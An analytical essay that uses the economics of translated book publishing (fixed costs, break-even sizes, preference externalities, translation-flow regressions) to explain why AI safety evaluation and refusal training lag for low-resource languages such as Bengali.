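# Translation Costs, Small Readerships and the Lag in AI Safety for Low-Resource Languages

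## The comparison and the terms it uses

Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal, with about 230 million native speakers. Researchers who build language software still commonly class it as "low-resource", a label for languages with little digital text or few datasets. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, attribute this to gaps in digital data infrastructure rather than a shortage of speakers. These gaps matter more now that companies offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a hundred or more languages. Most of the work to keep these models from giving harmful answers uses English.

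Bengali makes up very little of the web. Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, estimate its share of web content at less than 0.5%, and W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) puts it on fewer than 0.1% of websites. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a standard source of training text, was 0.10% Bengali and 1.76% Polish in the figures that *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) uses. The same table gives Bengali 273 million speakers worldwide and Polish 41 million, so Polish has more than a hundred times the presence per speaker. The number of speakers cannot explain Bengali's small share, though languages with more speakers do tend to have more resources. When Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored the world's languages on their texts, software and documentation, the scores correlated only moderately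 with the number of speakers (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Book publishing suggests an explanation for the lag. A translator charges about the same for a novel whether the edition sells 500 copies or 50,000. The fee is a *fixed cost*, one that does not depend on how many people use the result, so the cost per copy is a hundred times higher for the small edition. Safety work on a language model also has fixed costs. Writing or translating test questions in a language and judging the answers costs the same however many people use the model in that language. If developers and researchers weigh such costs the way publishers do, languages with small audiences will get less of the work and get it later.

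Applied to raw speaker counts, though, this explanation makes the wrong prediction for Bengali. A cost spread over 230 million people is tiny per head, so Bengali should be among the first languages served. The explanation holds only with further assumptions. Perhaps the audience that matters is much smaller than the population, since a publisher counts likely buyers. Roy and Roy cite a survey in which only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh used the internet, against 71.4% in the towns. The fixed cost may also be higher for Bengali than for Polish, because the texts and datasets that would make the work cheaper are missing. Roy and Roy prefer a different explanation, in which decades of funding and design decisions centred on English and left Bengali out. Their explanation is more about priorities than cost per reader, but it is hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

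### How a translated edition comes about

Only a book's copyright holder can sell or give away the right to translate it. According to Translationista's *Getting the Rights to Translate a Work* (2017), the holder is often not the author. A foreign publisher that wants the book agrees a fee with the holder and signs a licence. *Translation Guidelines*, which the academic publisher Palgrave wrote for its authors, warns that securing a contract can take six months or more. The foreign publisher then usually has up to two years to bring out its edition.

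From then on, the foreign publisher does the work and takes the risk. It chooses and commissions the translator and decides how to present the book. *Frequently asked questions*, from the children's authors' society SCBWI, gives the same order of events for children's books. An editor goes through the translation, and a copyeditor corrects it. A printer then prints the book, and the copies go to shops. The number of copies of an edition printed at one time is called a *print run*.

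Nearly all the extra cost of publishing a translation comes before the first copy is sold. *How public funding could help the circulation of translated books*, a passage from the European Union's *Translators on the Cover* (2022), lists the translator's fee on top of the cost of the rights and possible extra editing, and adds that translated books have a harder time getting noticed in bookshops and the media. The publisher also saves some money, because the book has already succeeded in one market and someone else has paid to develop the writer. These upfront costs are fixed, whereas the *marginal cost* is the cost of serving one more reader, which is paper, printing and delivery for a printed book and close to nothing for an electronic one. The *break-even size* is the number of copies at which income just covers the fixed costs, and a publisher who expects to sell fewer has a reason not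 to publish the translation.

### How developers make a model safe, and how anyone checks

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Most of that writing comes from the web, so a language's share of the training text roughly follows its share of the web. Roy and Roy compare about 30 billion Bengali tokens (words or fragments of words) in one large collection for Indian languages with about 2 trillion English tokens in a separate collection, or about 67 English tokens for every Bengali one. Because the collections come from different projects, the ratio is reliable only to an order of magnitude. A model can still learn a good deal of a language during pretraining without anyone having planned for it.

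A model learns to decline harmful requests after pretraining, through *refusal training*, in which developers show it such requests with suitable refusals or reward it for refusing. Mustafa and Wu stress that this stage covers fewer languages than pretraining and relies mainly on English data. A model may therefore have learned to answer in Bengali during pretraining but learned what not to answer from data with hardly any Bengali in it.

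Many developers add a *guardrail model*, a separate classifier that checks what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) built one for Bengali, described in *BanglaShield*. It grades each user request as safe, offensive, harmful or severe before the chatbot receives it. It has 237 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes it less than a hundredth the size of the larger chatbots they tested. Hassan and Hossain (2026) describe a similar filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* and point out that it can be placed in front of quite different models without changing them. One team can therefore pay for a Bengali guardrail model once and several companies can use it, whereas each developer has to carry out refusal training on its own model. The word *safeguards* covers both refusal training and guardrail models.

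A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, which is called *over-refusal*. Hassan and Hossain name over-refusal as the main remaining drawback of their guardrail model, which too often blocks innocent requests in dialect or irregular spelling. *Deflection* is an off-target reply that neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model did not understand the request. Kabir and colleagues found something close to it when they wrote Bengali prompts in Latin letters, as many Bengalis do online. Two of their six models rarely complied with the harmful requests, but these two also responded appropriately to only 25% and 33% of prompts that were merely rude and called for a useful answer. Kabir and colleagues infer that the two models had failed to understand the text, a failure that would be mistaken for safety if only harmful answers were counted.

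A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model avoids harmful answers, usually with a fixed set of prompts and rules for scoring the replies. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) presents BanglaSafe, an evaluation that shows how much labour this can take. It has 879 prompts in 17 categories of harm, each category tied to a Bangladeshi statute or a documented institutional source. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts from real cases in newspapers, court reporting and charity files. A language model drafted the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line. The team then put every prompt to 18 models and had 15,822 replies to score.

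There were too many replies for a small team to read, so Islam and colleagues used an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a human. To test the judge, they had two native speakers independently label 300 replies. When labelling replies safe or unsafe, the judge agreed with the main annotator at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two speakers agreed with each other at 0.59. The judge was therefore about as consistent with a person as the two people were with each other, which supports using it but also suggests that the line between safe and unsafe is not sharp. Automation has not removed the fixed cost, because someone who reads Bengali still has to write or vet the prompts and check the judge.

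### Three meanings of "low-resource"

Massoud and Ahmadi found research papers applying "low-resource" or a similar term to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 such papers and found that they variously based the label on money and politics, the number of speakers and experts, missing data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. Bengali's classification also varies, since *Lost in Translation* (2023) lists it as a medium-resource language. A language with few speakers is not necessarily low-resource, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Finnish as the counterexample.

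Mustafa and Wu make the most useful distinction, between three kinds of scarcity. *Data scarcity* is a shortage of text for training. *Evaluation scarcity* is a lack of tests designed for the language. *Institutional scarcity* is a lack of research centres, trained annotators and members of the language community who help build the tests. Here, a low-resource language is one with any of these shortages, however many people speak it.

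Text, tests and institutions do not always occur together because they arise in different ways. Text accumulates as people write online, without anyone having to decide that a language should have it. A test exists only if someone chose to pay for it. Institutions take years to build but can then produce one dataset after another.

Persian has plenty of text. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, point to a single cleaned collection of 72.9 billion tokens and place Persian among roughly the twenty most visible languages on the web. But they find its *annotated* data, text that people have labelled for some purpose, patchy. They single out preference data, the records of which answers people judge better, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour. *A Unified Denoising and Adaptation Framework for Self-Supervised Bengali Dialectal ASR*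 (2025), on speech recognition, likewise traces Bengali's "paradoxical" status to a lack of annotated data. By contrast, Basque and Welsh score far higher in Massoud and Ahmadi's index than their small populations would suggest, and the two researchers credit dedicated institutional and community efforts.

Bengali is still short of text, but by 2026 it was not neglected in every respect. Mustafa and Wu now count it among the languages with the most native-written evaluation material in their review, and Islam and colleagues list half a dozen safety or moral-reasoning datasets that include Bengali, from 315 translated prompts in one to 3,750 in another. Much of this work comes from university researchers, though, and companies do not have to train or test their models on public datasets.

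The three scarcities also play different parts in the cost explanation. Missing text and missing annotators raise the fixed cost, which is meant to explain the missing evaluations. Anyone who treats the three as one risks using a language's "low-resource" status to explain its lack of safety tests, when that lack is part of why it was called "low-resource".

### Coverage and performance

*Coverage* means that a language is included in safety evaluation or safety training at all. *Performance* is how well the safeguards work in that language, and the *safety gap* is the difference between a model's safety results in English and in that language. A theory about fixed costs concerns what people choose to pay for, so it applies directly to coverage. It applies to performance only if paying for coverage improves the results, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

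A model's safety in a language may not match what was spent on that language. What a model learns in one language can carry over to another, which is called *cross-lingual transfer*, so a model that learned to refuse in English may also refuse in Bengali even if nobody spent anything on Bengali. A developer may also pay for Bengali training data and get little for it, if the data are poor translations or the model can barely process the language. Kabir and colleagues tested two guardrail models, IndicGuard, whose training covers Bengali, and PolyGuard, whose 17 training languages do not include it. IndicGuard let through 30.3% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script, and PolyGuard let through 32.7%. The models also differ in size and training method, so this comparison does not measure the value of Bengali coverage, but the figures alone do not show which model was trained on Bengali. A language's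 inclusion in a list of covered languages is generally weak evidence of safety in that language, and Massoud and Ahmadi warn that their own index records presence, not quality.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The cost explanation predicts that coverage will follow audience size, measured in likely users or buyers. It also predicts that grants and lower costs will bring in languages that would not otherwise be covered commercially. If languages with large, paying audiences lack coverage while unsubsidised languages with small audiences are well covered, something else is driving the choice.

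Publishing records from national libraries and the book trade are relevant to the first half of the comparison. Publishers Weekly describes a European study, *Books in Translation*, that combines the two sources. Such records show which books came out in which languages, but they omit books that a publisher costed and then dropped. They can therefore show whether the pattern predicted by the cost explanation is present, but not the publishers' decisions.

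Surveys of safety research have a similar limitation. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They read nearly 300 papers, excluded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded which languages each of the rest studied. This method measures published attention but misses private testing inside companies, which outsiders can learn about only from what developers disclose. Yong and colleagues distinguish between saying that a model supports a language and reporting safety training or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) in more than one language. A company that reports no such multilingual safety work may not have done any, or may have done it without reporting it.

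Researchers can measure the fixed cost from records such as annotators' hours and translators' fees, but these records cannot show that the cost deterred anyone. For performance, the clearest evidence comes from controlled tests that put the same request to the same model in two languages, so that a difference in the answers is hard to attribute to the question. The answers may differ because the model lacks refusal training in one language or because it reads that language badly. Training experiments, in which researchers add safety examples in a language and compare the model before and after, are the most direct test of whether money spent on coverage improves protection, though a result on a small research model may not hold for a large commercial one.

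It is harder to find out why organisations chose one language over another. The histories of companies and public bodies sometimes record the reasons, and a stated reason is better than a guess from a correlation. But organisations tend to publish the choices they are proud of, and if nobody discussed a language, there is no record of why it was left out.

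## How a fixed cost decides which translations are made

A publisher considering a translated novel has to set a fairly certain cost against an uncertain number of sales. Let F be the fixed cost of the edition, p the publisher's income from each copy and c the marginal cost of that copy. Each sale leaves p − c towards the fixed cost, so a publisher who sells n copies makes (p − c)n − F. The break-even size is the n at which this comes to zero:

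n* = F / (p − c)

Suppose a novel sells for 20, in any currency. The translator charges 12,000, and the rights, editing and design cost another 8,000, so the fixed cost F is 20,000. After the bookshop's share, printing and the author's royalty, the publisher keeps 8 from each copy. The edition breaks even at 20,000 / 8 = 2,500 copies.

| Copies sold | Translator's fee per copy | Publisher's result |
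|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.00 | loss of 16,000 |
| 2,000 | 6.00 | loss of 4,000 |
| 2,500 | 4.80 | breaks even |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | profit of 140,000 |

The translator's fee for a novel is fixed, so when it is spread over 500 copies, the fee alone is more than the price of each book, but over 20,000 copies it is 3% of the price.

The fee in the example is realistic. *Economics of Literary Translation* (Ginsburgh, Weber and Weyers, 2008) reports an estimate by the sociologist Abram de Swaan that translation accounts for about 30% of the price of a 300-page book with 2,000 copies in circulation, the same share as the example's $6 out of $20. American translators commonly get 12 to 16 cents a word, according to PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* (2026), so $12,000 would pay for a novel of 75,000 to 100,000 words. A publisher of translations gave a lower fee in a 2008 talk, the University of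 Rochester's *Publishing Models, Translations, and the Financial Collapse (Part 4)*: $8,750 for a 70,000-word novel, or about $4.40 per copy at the ordinary U.S. sales of around 2,000 copies for a literary translation.

The margin of 8 looks generous compared with the accounts that Galley Beggar Press, a small British publisher, gives in *What Does a Book Cost?* (2023). When a large bookseller orders a book priced at £10.99, the press receives £5.49, of which £3.04 is left after the royalty, distribution and returns. Each copy in a run of 3,000 costs between £2.83 and £3.50 to produce, and about 40% of that is set-up. If only the other 60% counts as marginal cost, the press keeps roughly £1 per copy, or a tenth of the price, compared with four tenths in the example. With a margin of a tenth, the invented edition would need 10,000 buyers.

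F also includes more than the translator's fee. A later part of the same 2008 talk, University of Rochester's *Publishing Models, Translations, and the Financial Collapse (Part 6)*, gives break-even sizes of about 5,000 copies at a nonprofit press and 15,000 to 20,000 at a commercial house, because the commercial house has higher rent, salaries and other overheads for each book. At a margin of 8, these sizes imply fixed costs of about 40,000 for the nonprofit press and 120,000 to 160,000 for the commercial house. The translator's 12,000 would then be a tenth or less of the commercial house's fixed costs. The speaker similarly called $10,000 "pocket change" for a large publisher that expected a book to sell in the hundreds of thousands. Large houses avoid translations mainly because they expect them to sell badly, and the fee is decisive only for presses that are already close to breaking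 even.

The translator's fee is not entirely fixed either. The head of one independent press told PEN America that the fee it offers reflects the book's expected sales. Translators therefore absorb part of the loss from a small readership by accepting lower pay, and some books are published that would not have been at the standard rate.

### Worthwhile books that nobody publishes

A book that fails to break even may still be worth more than it costs. The edition that would lose 4,000 would sell 2,000 copies at 20 each. If its buyers were willing to pay 25 on average, they would gain 5 each, or 10,000 in total, and the book would be worth 6,000 more than it cost. The publisher would receive none of that 10,000 and would turn the book down to avoid the loss. A higher price would recover some of the 10,000 but would also drive away readers who value the book at only a little over 20.

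In 1976 the economist Michael Spence analysed this as a problem of product selection. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) summarises his argument that whether a firm can cover its costs depends partly on how far it can charge customers different prices and how far similar products divert customers. A publisher that could charge every reader exactly what a book was worth to them would publish every book worth more than its cost. Without that ability, it may leave some of those books unpublished. Substitution can have the opposite effect. A new thriller may earn most of its money from people who would otherwise have bought a different thriller, so its sales overstate what it adds. A market with fixed costs can therefore offer too many products of one kind and too few of another.

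People with unusual tastes tend to be the worst served. In Waldfogel's example, someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too. He calls this benefit that people with similar tastes bring each other a *preference externality*. The same reasoning applies to drugs for rare diseases, where too few patients share a condition to pay for developing a treatment.

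A larger group can also leave a smaller one worse off. In another of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people in a town eat only apples, and five others prefer bananas but will buy apples if they have to, so an apple seller survives. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, so the apple seller is left with five and closes, and the people who eat only apples have no fruit to buy. If a seller needed only one customer to survive, the town would have both sellers.

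Waldfogel looked for these effects in 246 American radio markets in 1997. The average market had 24.5 commercial stations, of which 1.1 broadcast in Spanish. An extra million Black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations aimed at Black listeners, and an extra million white residents with 0.6 fewer. The number of Spanish-language stations likewise rose with the Hispanic population and fell with the non-Hispanic population. Although he controlled for region and commuting by car, he compared cities at a single date, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of the pattern. Still, the figures are hard to explain by total market size alone, and the number of people who want the same thing seems to be what matters.

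None of this proves that the smaller group gets less than it should. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, another study of radio, stresses that less variety for a minority is not in itself evidence of bias. If 50 people want a translation that costs 20,000, they would have to value it at more than 400 each, on average, for its absence to be a loss to society as a whole. There may be good reasons to publish it even if they value it less, but efficiency would not be among them.

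### Large languages and bilingual readers

The break-even formula concerns the language a book is translated into, while the economist Jacques Mélitz studied which languages publishers translate from. His *The impact of English dominance on literature and welfare* (2007) argues that the dominant language takes a disproportionate share of translations, to the detriment of world literature. In his model, as explained in the University of Rochester's *An Economic Model for the Lack of Translations into English*, a publisher can fill a place in its list with a local book, paying an author and an editor, or with a foreign one, paying a translator and the cost of finding and editing the book. When the foreign book costs more, its expected sales must at least match those of the weakest local title. Publishers therefore look for books that have already sold well, and success in the huge English-language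 market is the most convincing signal. Choosing ten books from one language is also cheaper than choosing them from ten, since one editor can read them all.

Ginsburgh and colleagues dispute that English is overrepresented in translation. They argue that many translations from English should be expected, because its roughly 400 million native speakers write many books. In their model, the number of translations between two languages grows with the number of speakers of each and shrinks with the cultural distance between them.

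In the break-even model, a translation's potential sales depend on how many people read the language it is translated into. PEN America points out that Tagalog, with almost 100 million speakers, and Tetum, with about a million, are both underrepresented among books in English. This is not good evidence against the model, because the buyers of a translation from Tagalog are readers of English, and their number has little to do with how many people speak Tagalog. A fair test would be the number of books that publishers translate into Tagalog.

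Readers who know two languages weaken the case for translating into the smaller one. Caminal (2010), in *Markets and linguistic diversity*, argues that the mere existence of bilingual consumers can bias a market against a minority language. Bilingual readers who prefer the minority language will still buy a book in the majority language. A publisher who brings out only the majority-language version therefore keeps many of the minority's readers, and a second version adds few sales.

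Caminal's main example is Catalonia, where nearly everyone reads Spanish and about half the population speaks Catalan at home. Only about 20% of the books people read there, excluding textbooks, and hardly any of the films they watch are in Catalan. A book in Spanish can sell to 46 million people in Spain and several hundred million elsewhere. Caminal accepts that these figures can be read in more than one way, and he bases his argument on a formal model. He first assumes that each firm offers its product in only one language. If prices are fixed, no firm chooses the minority language, because it would sell less. If firms can set their own prices, some specialise in the minority language and charge its speakers more, but they still cannot collect the full value of their products, and the language has fewer products than would be best overall.

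The result changes when Caminal lets firms issue the same product in two languages. If translation is expensive, too few products are still issued in the minority language. But if translation becomes very cheap, the shortage can turn into an excess, because firms trying to win customers from their rivals may produce more translations than are worth making.

### Whether publishers decide this way

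Many people in publishing would say this account does not describe them. The Rochester essay on Mélitz objects that independent presses publish ten times as many translations as the big commercial houses, and that many of these books were never bestsellers at home. It adds that publishing is mostly "not all that economically sound". *Editorial policy and translation*, a scholarly handbook entry, describes publishers' choices as partly unconscious and as the result of cultural and political aims as well as economic ones. *Translation and the field of publishing* (Sapiro, 2008) draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's "economy of symbolic goods", in which prestige is a kind of wealth that publishers pursue alongside money.

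Galley Beggar cites trade figures in its accounts that seem to support them. By these figures, the median work of literary fiction sells 241 copies in its first year. Publishers would bring out very little literary fiction if they expected every title to break even, and in practice the profits from a few successful books cover the losses on many others.

This kind of cross-subsidy fits the formula if n is the average number of copies a publisher expects to sell, not the most likely number. Suppose a novel has a 95% chance of selling 240 copies and a 5% chance of selling 50,000. On average it sells 2,728, just over the break-even size of 2,500, so a publisher with many such books can expect to gain by taking it on, even though it will almost certainly lose money. In a small language, the occasional bestseller covers much less of the losses on other books. If the most a book can sell is 5,000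 copies, the average falls to 478.

The formula can include prestige as V, the amount the publisher would give up to have published the book. The break-even size becomes (F − V) / (p − c), so a publisher who values the prestige at 4,000 will accept 2,000 sales instead of 2,500. The number of readers still matters, because a book with 500 buyers would need a V of 16,000.

Learning to find good books in a language is also partly a fixed cost. One editor told PEN America that a French or German submission arrives every day, while finding books from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or the Arab world takes a lot of research. If a press spends 30,000 learning to find good Bengali books, that adds 30,000 to the cost of a translation if it publishes only one, but 3,000 per translation if it publishes ten. A press would therefore concentrate its translations in languages it already knows, however good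 the books in other languages are.

These replies make the model harder to test. Because nobody can observe V, the model can explain any single decision after the fact, since a publisher who took on a hopeless book must have valued it highly. Only patterns across many books can show that the model is wrong, such as whether languages with fewer buyers get fewer titles and whether grants change that.

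The replies also don't address how publishers affect the size of the audience. The model takes that size as given, but PEN America describes a circle in which publishers expect translations to fail, spend little on promoting them, and then treat the poor sales as confirmation. If this is right, publishers would still be following a break-even rule, but the small readership used to explain their decisions would partly result from those decisions.

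### The same rule for AI safety

A developer deciding whether to pay for Bengali refusal training or a Bengali safety evaluation faces a similar calculation. Let N(L) be the number of people who use its model in language L, b(L) the benefit to the developer from covering one of them, and F(L) the fixed cost of covering the language. The developer covers L when

b(L) × N(L) > F(L)

The benefit b(L) might come from keeping a subscription that the user would otherwise cancel, or from avoiding a lawsuit or scandal. It includes only what the safety work adds, because the model may already answer in Bengali without that work. The rule leaves out benefits that do not grow with the number of users, such as meeting a legal duty.

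The break-even number of users is F(L) / b(L). Bengali might fall short of it because its online audience is small, because the fixed cost is high, or because each user brings in little money. Bilingual users can lower b(L) further, because the developer keeps customers who will switch to English when the Bengali answers are bad.

The rule also implies a delay for smaller languages when use is growing. Suppose the number of users doubles every year in every language, and b and F are the same everywhere. A language with a tenth as many users as another reaches the threshold about 3.3 years later, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If its fixed cost is also twice as high, the delay is a year longer. A language whose use stops growing before it reaches the threshold never gets covered unless its costs fall or someone else pays.

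Four predictions follow, of which the first three concern coverage and the last concerns performance.

1. Coverage follows paying users more than speakers. In Ginsburgh and colleagues' model of books, the number of titles that publishers translate into a language rises with its speakers' literacy and income as well as with their number. If developers reason in the same way, they will cover a language with 40 million well-off customers before one with 200 million speakers who mostly cannot pay. If the number of speakers turned out to predict coverage better than revenue or use did, the explanation would be in trouble.

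2. Cheaper translation widens coverage. If the fee in the invented example falls from 12,000 to 3,000, the break-even size drops from 2,500 copies to 1,375, and every book with an expected readership between the two becomes worth publishing. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, has reasoned in just this way. It plans to use AI to translate books into English that, in the words of Publishers Weekly's *Taylor & Francis to Translate Books into English Using AI* (2025), would otherwise have "too small of an audience" to justify a human translator. The company will take proposals in over 30 languages, according to its own announcement, *Taylor & Francis to make more translated books available more quickly* (2025), but it will still pay for copyediting and for review by its editors, so the fixed cost shrinks without disappearing. Nuanxed, a firm that uses AI to translate commercial fiction,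 had produced more than 900 translations by the time of The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature?* (2025). That is a large number for one company, though it does not show that languages with few readers got a share of them. The equivalent for safety work would be machine translation of English test prompts, which should bring in languages that developers had left out. Mélitz gives a reason for caution, since he expects better technology for distributing books to increase the advantage of the dominant language.

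3. Subsidy creates coverage below the break-even size. A grant of 12,000 would cut the break-even size of the example from 2,500 copies to 1,000. Grants of about this size exist. The National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, gave 22 translators working from 17 languages a total of $325,000 in 2025, or nearly $15,000 each, as PEN America reports. In a 2022 survey cited in Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated* (2026), 36% of translators relied on their publisher's getting a grant in order to be paid at all. Daniel Slager of Milkweed Editions admitted there that he was not sure he would have taken one poetry collection without foreign money. Such testimony suggests that grants decide some cases, but subsidies also go to books that would have appeared anyway. In AI safety, the languages with few paying users that nevertheless have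 evaluations should mostly be those for which a government, foundation or university paid, and the work should tend to stop when the money does.

4. Once someone has paid the fixed cost, the small language gets a product as good as the large one's. The reader of an edition of 500 copies gets the whole novel, just as the reader of an edition of 50,000 does. If safety work is similar, a model with refusal training in Bengali should refuse harmful requests about as reliably in Bengali as in English. The prediction is less secure than the other three even for books, because quality is itself something a publisher can spend more or less on. Waldfogel notes that better radio programmes cost more and attract more listeners, and he sets this aside to keep his analysis simple. Translators' rates in the 2022 survey ran from 1 cent a word to more than 40, and a publisher expecting few sales has every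 reason to offer the lower end. A developer can likewise call a language covered after paying for a few hundred machine-translated prompts. A safety gap that remained after equal spending would count against the prediction, whereas a gap that remained after a token effort would show only that the developer had bought less.

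## What publishing records show about which books are translated

UNESCO, the cultural agency of the United Nations, keeps a bibliography of translated books, the *Index Translationum*. National libraries and bibliographic centres in about a hundred countries have supplied its entries since 1979. Ginsburgh and colleagues used it to test whether languages with more readers get more titles. They counted the titles translated between 1979 and 2002 from each of 19 European languages into each of 26, counting literature separately from other books. They had 471 flows, such as Danish into French or Polish into Greek, after leaving out four pairs for which they had no measure of linguistic distance.

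### Readers, income and the number of titles

Their model starts with a reader. The average reader of language j has Rⱼ hours for translated books, and Rⱼ rises with the literacy and income of the people who speak j. A book from language i takes r(1 + Dᵢⱼ) hours to read, where D is the distance between the two languages, because a novel from an unfamiliar culture is slower going. The reader wants some books from everywhere but more from languages with many speakers, which have more authors. The weight βᵢ expresses this preference. Finally, a factor Hⱼ scales the result up from one reader to the whole market. It grows with the population, since people in a small, close-knit country tend to read the same books and people in a large, scattered one do not. The number of titles translated from i into j is then

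tᵢⱼ = Hⱼ × Rⱼ × βᵢ / (r(1 + Dᵢⱼ))

To estimate this from data, Ginsburgh and colleagues fitted an equation in logarithms:

ln tᵢⱼ = α₁ ln Pᵢ + α₂ ln Pⱼ + α₃ ln Dᵢⱼ + α₄ ln Lⱼ + α₅ ln Wⱼ + α₆ + vᵢⱼ

Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the numbers of native speakers of the source and destination languages, Lⱼ and Wⱼ are literacy and income per head among speakers of the destination language, and vᵢⱼ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. D is the share of 200 basic meanings, such as "father" and "mother", for which the two languages have unrelated words. It is close to 0 for Czech and Slovak and 1 for English and Finnish. Each α is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the number of titles changes when its variable rises by 1%.

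| Variable that rises by 1% | Change in literary titles | Change in other titles |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the source language | +0.76% | +0.87% to +0.88% |
| Speakers of the destination language | +0.35% to +0.43% | +0.55% to +0.63% |
| Distance between the languages | −1.00% to −1.05% | −1.26% to −1.31% |
| Literacy, destination language | +3.65% to +3.95% | no clear effect |
| Income per head, destination language | +0.45% to +0.52% | +1.02% to +1.08% |

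The ranges cover different versions of the equation. With an elasticity of 0.42, a language with ten times as many speakers as another gets about 2.6 times as many literary titles (10^0.42), or about a quarter as many per speaker, if the two are alike in everything else. Ginsburgh and colleagues attribute the lower number per speaker to the larger language's supply of books by its own authors. The pattern is also consistent with the break-even model, in which a title needs roughly the same number of buyers in any language. A small language therefore gets the books with the broadest appeal, and each increase in readers brings in books that interest a smaller share of them.

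The income figures bear on the prediction that paying customers matter more than speakers. In the version of the literary equation with an elasticity of 0.42 for speakers, the elasticity for income per person is 0.45. Because the two are nearly equal, the number of titles rises with the speakers' total income, and it hardly matters how many people share that income. By this estimate, a language with 40 million speakers gets as many literary titles as one with 200 million if its speakers are about four and a half times as rich. For other books, they need to be only 2.7 times as rich.

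Literacy seems to have the strongest effect. If literacy rises by a tenth, say from 80% to 88%, the equation predicts about 40% more literary titles. But UNESCO had no literacy rates for some of the rich countries, so Ginsburgh and colleagues set those at 100%. Most of the other languages in the sample are also spoken in countries where nearly everyone can read, so the estimate probably depends on a handful of languages, such as Portuguese and Spanish, with many speakers in Latin America.

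### Small languages with many translations

Anyone who expects small languages to go without translations will be surprised by the number of literary titles per head.

| Language | Translations into it, per 1,000 speakers | Translations from it, per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 14.3 | not given |
| Danish | 5.73 | 1.33 |
| Estonian | 5.48 | not given |
| French | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Polish | 0.48 | 0.11 |
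| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| English | 0.043 | 0.95 |
| Ukrainian | 0.041 | not given |

Icelandic speakers have more than 300 times as many translated titles per head as English speakers, partly because more books are translated from English than from any other language, and English speakers can read those books in the original. Still, the Nordic countries are a clear counterexample to the idea that small readerships miss out on translations.

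The figures per head also overstate how well small languages are served, because any number of people can read the same translated novel. A reader's choice depends on the total number of titles in their language, and by that measure English ranks above Icelandic. Multiplying each rate by the number of speakers gives roughly 4,000 literary titles over the whole period for Icelandic, with about 300,000 speakers, and 17,000 for English, with about 400 million. Icelandic readers had about a quarter of the choice, which is remarkably good for a language with less than a thousandth of the speakers. Safety evaluations are similar, since a Bengali speaker needs one good evaluation to exist, however many other people speak Bengali.

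Ukrainian is harder to explain by the number of speakers. Publishers brought out fewer literary translations in Ukrainian than in Icelandic, both per head and in total. At its own rate per head, Ukrainian would need more than 100 million speakers to match Icelandic's total, and it has fewer than half that. Low incomes are one likely reason. Another is that many Ukrainians also read Russian, so publishers could reach them with a Russian edition instead of a Ukrainian one, as in Caminal's account of Catalan. Under Soviet rule, the state decided what to publish for the first half of the period, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Estonia was also under Soviet rule and had over 130 times as many titles per head. Some Ukrainian titles may also be missing from the records.

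### What the regression cannot settle

Ginsburgh and colleagues mention what a translation costs, but their equation has no cost term. They derive everything from how readers spend their time, and their model doesn't include a publisher with a fixed cost to recover. Their reader-based theory and the break-even model, which is based on publishers' costs, both predict more titles where there are more readers with more money. The results are therefore consistent with the break-even model but don't favor it over the reader-based one. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary the cost of translation while keeping the audience the same.

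The choice of languages is a more serious problem for anyone interested in neglected ones. Ginsburgh and colleagues kept to the main official languages of Europe, which excluded Catalan, and they dropped Albanian and Moldavian because publishers had translated too few titles. Researchers cannot learn much about why some languages get few translations from a sample that leaves those languages out. The sample also has no Asian or African languages. Bengali has far more speakers than most of the languages studied, and their incomes are far lower, so applying the elasticities to Bengali means extrapolating well beyond the data.

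Scholars have long distrusted the *Index*. Countries define "book" differently, and some include doctoral dissertations and company reports. The numbers also jump from year to year. Ginsburgh and colleagues reply that "literature" is a fairly clear category and that adding up many years smooths out the jumps. This seems fair for the broad pattern but less so for a single language such as Ukrainian. For a time, researchers could not check the data. *Choosing Books for Translation* (Vimr, 2022) notes that by December 2021 the database had been offline for almost two years.

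### Central and peripheral languages

The sociologist Johan Heilbron drew a different lesson from the same database. As Vimr summarises the theory, Heilbron ranks languages by the share of the world's translated books that come from each. English is "hypercentral", because it was the source of more than half of all translations around 1980. A few other languages are central or semi-peripheral. Most are peripheral, each the source of less than 1%. Books are translated mainly from more central languages into less central ones, and a central language can also act as a go-between for two peripheral ones.

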